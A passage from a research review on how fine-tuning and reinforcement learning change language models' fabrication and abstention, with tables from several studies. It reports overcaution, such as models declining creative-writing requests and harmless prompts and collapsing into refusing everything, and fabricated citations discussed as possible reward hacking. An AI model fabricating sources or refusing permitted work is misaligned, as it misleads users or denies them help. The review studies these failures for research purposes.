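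Becker and colleagues then ran UnknownBench with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that fell on unanswerable questions. With equal numbers, the share of answerable questions declined is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

The table applies this to their results.

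| Unanswerable questions contain | Ordinary SFT: unanswerable declined | Ordinary SFT: answerable declined | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable declined | Recall Rewrite: answerable declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| False premises | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Altered nouns | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite reduced the false acceptance rate on invented concepts from roughly 56% to 34%, but it more than doubled refusals on real things. Some of those refusals may have been justified.

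A rough calculation suggests that Recall Rewrite did not make the model better at telling real things from invented ones. Suppose the model computes how unfamiliar each name is and declines above some cutoff. If the values for real and invented things form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves follows from the two refusal rates. That distance is 1.04 standard deviations after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.05 after Recall Rewrite. Under these assumptions, the training mainly lowered the cutoff. By the same measure, the model got somewhat better at spotting altered nouns and somewhat worse at spotting false premises.

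Becker and colleagues emphasise the F-score, which combines recall and precision. On invented concepts it rose from 56.4 to 68.8, but a program that declined every question would score 66.7, so the rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

Recall Rewrite did better on obscure real people. Asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, the model declined 252, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Almost all of the 252 were people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. True claims fell from about 5,100 to 2,600, and false ones from roughly 9,000 to 2,000.

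An experiment by Becker and colleagues is the best evidence so far that imitation can cause fabrication. They trained three versions of a model on the same questions with the same 302 refusals, and changed only the share of known claims in the other answers.

| Known share of the claims that need knowledge | Biographies declined, of 500 | Claims supported, where the model answered |
|---|---|---|
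| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

When half of these claims were unknown, the 302 refusals had almost no effect. The versions trained on unknown claims declined invented concepts only about as often as the ordinary model did. Overwritten facts can't easily explain why a model would stop declining. Kang and colleagues' account predicts it, because it holds that training on detailed answers about unfamiliar things teaches the model to give such answers. The experiment deserves repeating, since it used a single small model and the answers contained fewer claims when a larger share of them were unknown.

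### Labels that go out of date

The label "unknown" applies only to the model tested, at the time of testing. When Becker and colleagues tested another base model, OLMo 3 7B, on the same answers, it failed to recall 7,685 claims, compared with 8,199 for Qwen. Developers therefore have to redo the labels for every new model.

The labels can also become wrong during training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes a test in which Llama 3 8B trained briefly on exam questions it already answered well. Its accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had been getting right less than half the time. If one of those improving questions had been labeled with a refusal before training, the model would have learned to decline a question it was about to get better at.

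This may be why *R-Tuning* lost so many right answers on familiar subjects. The 13-billion-parameter base model got 42% of those questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%, but the version trained with refusals answered only 44%, close to the share the base model had got right. Some of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning may have been better guessing, such as learning that "French" is a common answer to questions about someone's native language. Even so, relabelling seems to have fixed too early which questions the model would treat as beyond its knowledge. *KARL* (2026), which proposes reinforcement learning instead, criticises fixed labels for the same reason.

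Testing a claim properly is also hard. Becker and colleagues' pipeline deleted the true statement that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, which three answers got wrong.

### Learning the phrase without the judgement

Most refusal training repeats a few stock sentences, and a model may learn to give them in response to the wrong cue. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an extreme case. Half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts omitted that instruction, the model failed on every unanswerable question. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, but the failure doesn't seem specific to that method.

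Research on refusing harmful requests supports the same conclusion. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal sentences in the training data made models react to superficial features of requests and decline harmless ones. Training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock sentence, reduced these false refusals. Recall Rewrite relies on a stock sentence about having insufficient information, and the trained model also used it where it made no sense. The model declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

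The two kinds of refusal can also interfere with each other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to decline questions they couldn't answer before learning to decline harmful ones kept their ability to answer factual questions, while models trained in the opposite order lost much of it.

### How little of this concerns invented things

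Most of these experiments used real facts, many of them obscure. Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts because they feared a model might handle them differently. Zhang and colleagues asked about invented things but not their real counterparts. Of these experiments, only Becker and colleagues' test measures how a model handles both.

The Recall Rewrite model still accepted a third of the invented concepts, although Cheang and colleagues' findings about unfamiliar subjects suggest that invented names should be the easier case. The *R-Tuning* models accepted almost none. The share of refusals in training probably explains much of the gap. Refusals made up 9% of Becker and colleagues' training answers, and probably more than half in parts of *R-Tuning*. When Becker and colleagues cut their training refusals from 302 to 100, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252.

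Developers can therefore set how often a model declines by changing the mix of training examples. To find out whether they can also teach it to decline on the right names, researchers would need to train on obscure real facts, vary the share of refusals, and test each version on invented, obscure and well-known names together. If the refusal rate rose much faster on invented names than on well-known ones at every share tested, the model would have learned to tell them apart to some extent, as well as to decline more often.

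## The same model before and after each training stage

A fine-tuning experiment can isolate one ingredient, such as the share of refusals in the training answers, but to see the effects of a developer's full course of assistant training, researchers compare checkpoints saved after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published these checkpoints for Tülu 3, which it built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

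Because the checkpoints share the same pretraining, any difference between them comes from later training. It remains unclear which part of a stage caused the difference, because each stage has its own data, reward and settings. If a model fabricates more after SFT, the example answers may have contained facts it hadn't learned, or too few refusals. The model may also have started answering questions it previously left unanswered. The order of the stages matters too, because each one starts from the model the previous stage produced.

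### Early measurements from OpenAI

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT measured how often models made things up in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the reply should use only what the text contains. GPT-3, the base model, did so in 41% of replies and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's announcement of the model separated the training stages and gave slightly different figures of 41% for GPT-3, 8% after SFT and 17% after RLHF. Goldberg's readers debated this pattern. The tasks needed no stored facts, so the figures would be weak evidence about invented people, places and works even if they didn't pool model sizes.

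GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the probability it gave its answers and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4. But the model had to pick an option every time, so we can't tell from this whether it had become more likely to fabricate.

### Fabricated citations

Naboulsi (2026) tracked fabrication across the training stages in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The main comparison covers twelve checkpoints, four each from Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, another of the institute's models. The 900 questions concern US federal court rulings, academic research and medical research. A third are about well-known works, a third about rarely cited real works, and a third about invented works. Naboulsi searched several databases and rejected any invented title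 that resembled a real one.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 replies in all. A reply counts as fabricated if at least one of its citations is fabricated. A reply with no citations counts as honest, even if the model ignored the question. This rule favours the base models, which seldom cited anything.

| Stage | Replies with a citation, Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
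|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 19% | 5% |
| After SFT | 62% | 67% | 55% |
| After DPO | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Final release | 80% | 84% | 76% |

Naboulsi estimates that, for the obscure works, the share of replies with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. These figures apply only to the obscure works, although the paper's abstract presents them as a general rise. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the rise was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

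Most of the increase came with SFT. Across all the questions, the odds of a fabricated citation (the number of replies with one divided by the number without) were 10 times as high after SFT as in the base models. They rose to 17 times the base level after DPO and stayed there in the final releases. The last stage for the Tülu models was RLVR, so reinforcement learning neither increased nor reduced the problem. This is unsurprising, because that stage rewarded correct mathematics and obedience to instructions that a program could check, and did not penalize invented references.

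Fabrication was initially more common for non-existent works than for well-known ones, but its odds rose proportionally less. For academic questions, Naboulsi's published coefficients imply a rise from about 29% to 67% for non-existent works and from about 6% to 47% for well-known ones, which are similar increases in percentage points. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that each stage changes the odds by the same factor.

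Naboulsi suspected that training had rewarded models for looking well sourced, whether or not the sources were real. If so, fabrication should have risen fastest for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. Naboulsi published this prediction before collecting any data, but the rise was about as steep for obscure works as for well-known ones, and slightly less steep when the three extra checkpoints were included. Adding those checkpoints raised the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 73% to 83%, so the larger comparison is better evidence that fabrication did not rise fastest for obscure works.

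The estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation varied greatly with the prompt. The table compares prompts that contained only the question with prompts that also asked for at least two academic citations.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Later stages | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or 41.5 points when all fifteen checkpoints are included. The fall in the base models is less reliable than the rise after post-training. One of the added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B, rose from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. Adding the checkpoints barely changed the post-training rise. Longer replies don't fully explain that rise, since a prompt that asked for several detailed paragraphs produced fabricated citations only about 45% of the time.

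A model that can't recall two relevant works can satisfy the request only by inventing them. When asked for citations, the original three base models mostly stopped citing anything, which kept their fabrication rate low but would hardly seem careful to a user. Naboulsi accepts that obedience alone could explain the result, even if training never rewarded fake sources. This explanation also suggests a simple partial remedy, which is to ask models to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. With that prompt, 32% of replies contained a citation, compared with 68% for the question alone.

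Still, an ordinary reward could easily favour the fabricating models. Naboulsi trained a scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without checking whether the works existed. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's reply above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in 52% of pairs where both replies had the same number of citations, so the scores depended mostly on that number. A reward model that scored replies this way would encourage fabrication, but Naboulsi did not change any model's reward to test this.

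The absolute rates, including the 56.7% figure, are uncertain because another language model, using web searches, judged whether most of the citations were real. In a hand-check of 150 citations, about 78% of those marked as fabricated really were, and the process caught about 78% of the fabricated ones. Errors of that size can't account for a tenfold rise in the odds at SFT.

### Greater confidence in wrong answers

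Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at how sure a model is of its mistakes. They gave five pairs of base models and assistants 22,267 trivia questions, all about real things, and asked for only the name that answered each one. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of its answer, combined as

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

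For example, an answer whose three pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 has a confidence of about 0.95. Huang and colleagues count a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence is at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of confident right and wrong answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, assistant |
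|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The exact multiples are unreliable because Huang and colleagues give conflicting counts for the same models. Qwen 3 8B's confident errors rise 35-fold in one comparison but tenfold, from 92 to 924, in another. They also report in one place that accuracy fell after assistant training and in another that it rose. Every set of counts still shows a large increase in confident errors.

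The main scoring checks whether the reply contains the right name, so "I don't know" would count as a wrong answer. This could have inflated the assistants' total errors, but it doesn't explain the confident ones. Two annotators read 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false statements.

A user sees the same wrong name whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 96%. In the table's data, the total number of wrong answers rose by only 14% to 24%, so most of the errors would have occurred without assistant training. But the models lost a warning sign that software could have used. In the base models, the variation in meaning between repeated answers was a fair guide to which ones were wrong, scoring 0.78 on a scale where chance is 0.5. In the assistants, it scored only 0.51. When Huang and colleagues asked the assistants the same questions ten more times, 68% of the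 confident errors kept recurring.

Some of this confidence depends on the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Huang and colleagues tested three assistants both with this format and with a bare prompt.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Assistant, bare prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

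They conclude that the changed parameters, rather than the format, account for most of the increase. Their counts support this only weakly, because removing the format eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen and 85% in Llama. But the format presumably has this effect because the models were trained on it, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Huang and colleagues also tested the four Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, which are among those Naboulsi used.

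| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

RLVR increased confident errors from 621 to 852, which Huang and colleagues present as a 37% rise. It also increased confident correct answers by about 740. The model became more confident in general, and three-quarters of the net increase in confident answers was in correct ones. Naboulsi found no increase in fabricated citations at this stage, so a model can apparently become more confident without making things up more often.

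DPO may be especially prone to this, because its loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the better answer and the worse one. When Huang and colleagues repeated DPO on Mistral 7B with the same data, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a version of DPO that capped the gap, accuracy held steady and the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes. Few developers would run eight passes, though, and after one pass the cap made almost no difference.

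### Invented names

Trivia questions about real things can't show whether a model accepts invented ones. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) ran a version of the *HalluLens* test of invented names on four base models. The false acceptance rate was 73% for Llama 3 8B, 94% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 87% for LLaDA 8B and 98.5% for Dream 7B. The last two are diffusion models, which fill in a whole reply over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right.

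Bang and colleagues found that the assistant version of Qwen 2.5 7B accepted only 64% of mixed names and 34% of generated ones. The two research groups didn't use identical settings, but the gap between their results is wide enough to suggest that assistant training made Qwen less likely to accept invented names. In UnknownBench, the chat version of Llama 2 13B also refused more of the unanswerable questions than the base version did.

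Assistant training doesn't always lower the rate that much. Among the assistants in Guo and Tan's study, a LLaDA model accepted 39% of invented entities, while Ling, a conventional model, accepted 80%.

The largest improvement is in Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions with open weights, data and training methods. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which added RLVR. The table gives the share of questions about invented names on which each release abstained. The names are of the same two kinds as in *HalluLens*.

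| Model | Kind of name | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Generated | 27.0% | 87.1% |
| 8B | Mixed from real names | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| 70B | Generated | 61.5% | 87.9% |
| 70B | Mixed from real names | 15.7% | 29.0% |

The new models declined nearly nine in ten questions about generated names but still answered most questions about mixed names. Mixed names were also harder for every model in *HalluLens*. The new release did no better on short questions about real things, so it hadn't generally become better at detecting when it lacked a fact.

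The 8B model also became far too cautious about safety. Over the course of its post-training, its refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a computer process, rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. A general tendency to refuse more could explain some of its gain on generated names, but not all of it, because that tendency should also have made the model decline many more of the mixed names.

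We can't credit the improvement to reinforcement learning alone, because the two releases differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues continued pretraining the 8B model on about 4 trillion more tokens (pieces of text, images and audio) and the 70B model on 2 trillion. They then applied SFT, RLVR and DPO, in that order, and trained the 8B model further to align it with a published charter of values. Any of these steps could have changed how the models respond to unfamiliar names.

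The excessive refusals probably appeared late in training. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million SFT examples were safety refusals, and Xu and colleagues say the later alignment stages account for most of the models' safety behaviour. They have published a checkpoint from each main stage, so other researchers could test at which stage abstention on invented names rose, and whether refusals of harmless prompts rose with it.

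### Training models to reason

Many recent models are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it usually covers. They tested models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions, many of which lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

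A typical failure involves a mathematics problem with an essential number missing. A model trained only on solvable problems has learned that there is always an answer, and may make up the missing number. A question about when an invented shop was founded could prompt the same habit, but most of the benchmark covers other kinds of unanswerable question, so the result may not extend to invented things.

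The closest before-and-after comparisons also give only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning (RL), because the two models they used, s1.1 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained, learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on other models' solutions. Those other models had been through RL, so s1.1 and the Llama version may have inherited a habit that RL encouraged, but we can't tell from the comparisons whether RL was responsible.

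### Why the results seem to conflict

Post-training appears to make models fabricate far more citations, yet accept fewer invented names. Much of this contradiction comes from how the studies score base models. Suppose someone asks a base model who wrote a nonexistent paper, and the model continues with two more questions, about which journal published the paper and how many people have cited it. Naboulsi would count this reply as honest because it cites nothing, but the *HalluLens* judge would probably count it as a false acceptance because it treats the paper as real. Such replies can therefore make assistant training look harmful in the first study and helpful in the second.

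Huang and colleagues showed the base models two worked examples, a question about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France. The examples get a base model to answer in the right form, but both end with a name, so they also imply that every question can be answered with one. An example that ended with "I don't know" might have produced more abstentions and fewer errors.

The prompts also differ in how easily an assistant can decline them. Naboulsi asks for two citations and Huang and colleagues ask for only a name, and both requests leave little room to decline. *HalluLens* asks for a description, and a model can more easily say instead that it has no record of the thing. An assistant that follows instructions well will probably look worse under the first two prompts than under the third, even if it recognises unfamiliar names equally well under all three.

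The remaining differences are in what the studies ask about and what they count. A model can get better at rejecting a name like Storyhouse while becoming more confident in a wrong answer about a real but obscure film. Apertus 1.5 shows part of this pattern. It got much better at rejecting generated names but no better at answering short questions about real things. A fall in the false acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a model has become more reliable about real but obscure entities.

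## Experiments that change the reward

Several groups of researchers have trained copies of one model on the same questions, scoring each copy's answers differently to isolate the effect of the reward. Comparisons of released checkpoints can't isolate this effect.

### One question, eight answers

Most of these experiments use GRPO. A grader gives a reward to each answer in a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

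advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

Suppose a model is asked eight times when Storyhouse was founded, and it abstains twice and invents a year six times. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so all eight responses score 0 and the model isn't updated in either direction. A three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average reward is then −0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of about +1.73 and each invented year about −0.58,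 so training makes abstention more likely.

The table adds similar groups for an obscure real shop and a well-known one.

| Shop | Answers in the group | Reward | Advantage if right | If abstaining | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Right-or-wrong | – | 0 | 0 |
| | | Three-way | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Obscure | 1 right, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
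| | | Three-way | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Well-known | 5 right, 2 abstentions, 1 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | | Three-way | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention on both real shops, and the invented shop does not offset this. The three-way reward deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it favours abstention whenever the model would be wrong more than 50% of the time.

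For the invented shop, the size of the penalty makes no difference. If the penalty for a fabrication were 3 points instead of 1, the standard deviation would triple too, and the advantages would stay the same. Any reward that scores abstention above fabrication gives the same result, so the details of a reward matter mainly for questions about real things.

### Training that never rewards abstention

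Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a right-or-wrong reward affects abstention. They used PPO, an older RL algorithm, to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all meant to be solvable. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after RL, in some cases by more than 80%. These are relative declines from rates that were already low. For example, the assistant version of Qwen 2.5 7B refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. *AbstentionBench* had found less abstention in models that learned to reason by imitation. These four models were themselves trained with RL, so their results are more direct evidence against a right-or-wrong reward.

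Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, and gave a point for refusing to answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for instance by deleting a fact that the solution needs. In one problem, someone writes consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The unanswerable version leaves out the number that the sequence starts from, so many answers are possible. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture explained that the problem had no single answer.

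The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused after training.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary RL | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary RL | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, assistant | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
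| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

After training on the mixture, three of the models refused far more often than they had before any RL. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to learn this. Accuracy on solvable mathematics problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by 10 points on a set of only 40 problems. When half of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable, the base Qwen model's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

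Song and colleagues take the results on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That is possible, but all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on them. The unanswerable factual questions also differ from questions about invented names. One asks where all aliens are located, which a model can decline to answer without recognising any name as unfamiliar.

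### A penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the three-way reward by training the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another language model as the grader. (This is not the Wei who led the work on SimpleQA.) They then tested the models on new CRAG questions and on three other question sets, two of which require combining several facts.

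The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% | 53% | 15% | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| SFT on correct answers | 25% | 75% | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| *R-Tuning* | 20% | 34% | 47% | 10% | 11% | 79% |
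| RLKF | 25% | 35% | 40% | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| RL, three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | 19% | 13% | 69% |

Llama's wrong answers fell by more than half while its right answers barely changed, partly because it got better at telling which questions it could answer. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward attempted every question, so its score shows roughly how many Llama could get right. Compared with that model, the one trained with the three-way reward gave 43 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 6 points fewer right ones. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced right answers by about 18 points. Qwen's tradeoff was a little worse, with 58 points fewer wrong answers and 10 points fewer right ones.

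An earlier method, RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback), dates from 2024. In the version that *KARL* describes, researchers sample a model's answers in advance, use their consistency to decide when it should answer or abstain, and then train it on those preferences with DPO. The effect didn't always carry over to new questions. After training on one set of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B declined 43% of new questions from the same set but fewer than 2% of questions from another trivia set, where its wrong answers rose from 33% to 57%.

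The best-known result from *TruthRL* is that hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt. Right answers also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without the documents, hallucinations fell by a similar amount, from 44.5% to 16.3%, but right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, so the gain in accuracy doesn't extend to factual recall.

Wei and colleagues also compared the method with DPO, again on Llama with documents. Averaged over the four sets, the untrained model was wrong 54% of the time. DPO reduced this to 51% and RL to 19%. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs from the model lowered the rate to 32% by the third round, but it rose to 43% in the fourth. This supports Goldberg's argument for scoring a model on its current answers, since a fixed set of pairs reflects what an earlier version could recall.

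### The errors that become expensive to remove

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When the reward for abstaining is higher, a model must be more likely to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The experiments used Llama on CRAG with documents provided.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Declined |
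|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every right one lost. Moving from 0 to +0.5 lost more right answers than it removed wrong ones. A model should behave this way, because the answers it gives up in the second step have a 50% to 75% chance of being right. But it means that nearly a fifth of the replies were still wrong when most of the reductions that lose few right answers had already been made.

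Model size made little difference to this result. On the same test, Wei and colleagues trained six models ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models were wrong on 26% to 45% of the questions before training and on 16% to 22% afterwards.

The remaining errors seem to occur mostly on questions the model can sometimes answer. On a subset of questions so hard that almost no method got any right, the trained Llama declined 84.5% and answered 15.5% wrongly. Models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly. These questions are about real things, but they resemble questions about invented things because the model has almost no chance of answering correctly.

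### When abstention takes over

Too high a reward for abstaining can make a model stop answering altogether. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen 3 4B: right | Wrong | Declined |
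|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse of Granite, an IBM model, is much too large to be chance. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. That is below the 50% threshold, so with a reward of 0 for abstaining, always abstaining already scored better than answering everything. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything still scored slightly better than always abstaining, even with a reward of +0.3 for abstaining.

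The opposite problem appeared on mathematics questions without answer options. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, and RL alone left its abstention rate at 0% because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" on a random 30% of examples. RL then produced 35% right answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions. RL alone had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so adding the fine-tuning step lowered right answers by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8.

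*KARL* traces how a fixed three-way reward can cause such a collapse in Llama 3.1 8B. Early in training, most groups that contain an abstention have only abstentions and wrong answers, like the Storyhouse group, and all of these push the model towards abstaining. As it abstains more, it produces fewer right answers that could push it the other way. Once every answer in every group is an abstention, all the advantages are 0 and learning stops. With 64 questions in each training step, Llama soon reached 100% abstention. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy.

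Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* *and the KL Anchor*, explain why the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent this. Suppose a model decides whether to answer with probability *p*. Both the reward's effect on that decision and the pull back towards the starting model are proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.25, but at *p* = 0.001 it is about 0.001. Both forces therefore weaken together as the model answers less often. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards 0, so a developer watching only that curve would think training was going well.

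In their analysis, the model collapses into abstaining only if three conditions hold: answering everything loses points on average, abstaining is a separate action, and the questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer. Training on hard questions can then make the model abstain on easy ones too. If the model decided separately for each question, it would learn to answer the easy ones.

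To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, and monitored it on 500 other questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the facts. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a larger Qwen model, the probability fell just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps, far more than the 500 steps that Jha and colleagues allowed.

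These experiments forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, and Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. A collapse into refusing everything may therefore be less likely in ordinary training. Che and colleagues suggest that the three-way reward worked in *TruthRL* because its training questions were easy enough on average. That fits the version with documents. Without documents, however, Llama and Qwen both got more CRAG questions wrong than right and neither began refusing everything, so a collapse evidently isn't inevitable even when answering everything would lose points.

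Che and colleagues also show that GRPO can cancel the developer's choice of penalty for wrong answers. If seven answers in a group are abstentions and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 4.5. If the eighth is right, its advantage is +2.65. A model that mostly abstains therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although a penalty of 4.5 points should require 82%.

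### A reward that follows what the model can answer

*KARL* avoids the collapse by making the reward for abstaining depend on the group. If at least one answer in the group is right, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions lose a point, like wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions earn a point. The test runs again each time the question comes up, so its result can change as the model learns, unlike the fixed labels in *R-Tuning*.

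Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and the other half use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to attempt answers. In the second, all the questions use the new reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions. Using only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage failed because the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

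The researchers trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set, and used others from the same set for this comparison.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen 2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
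| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

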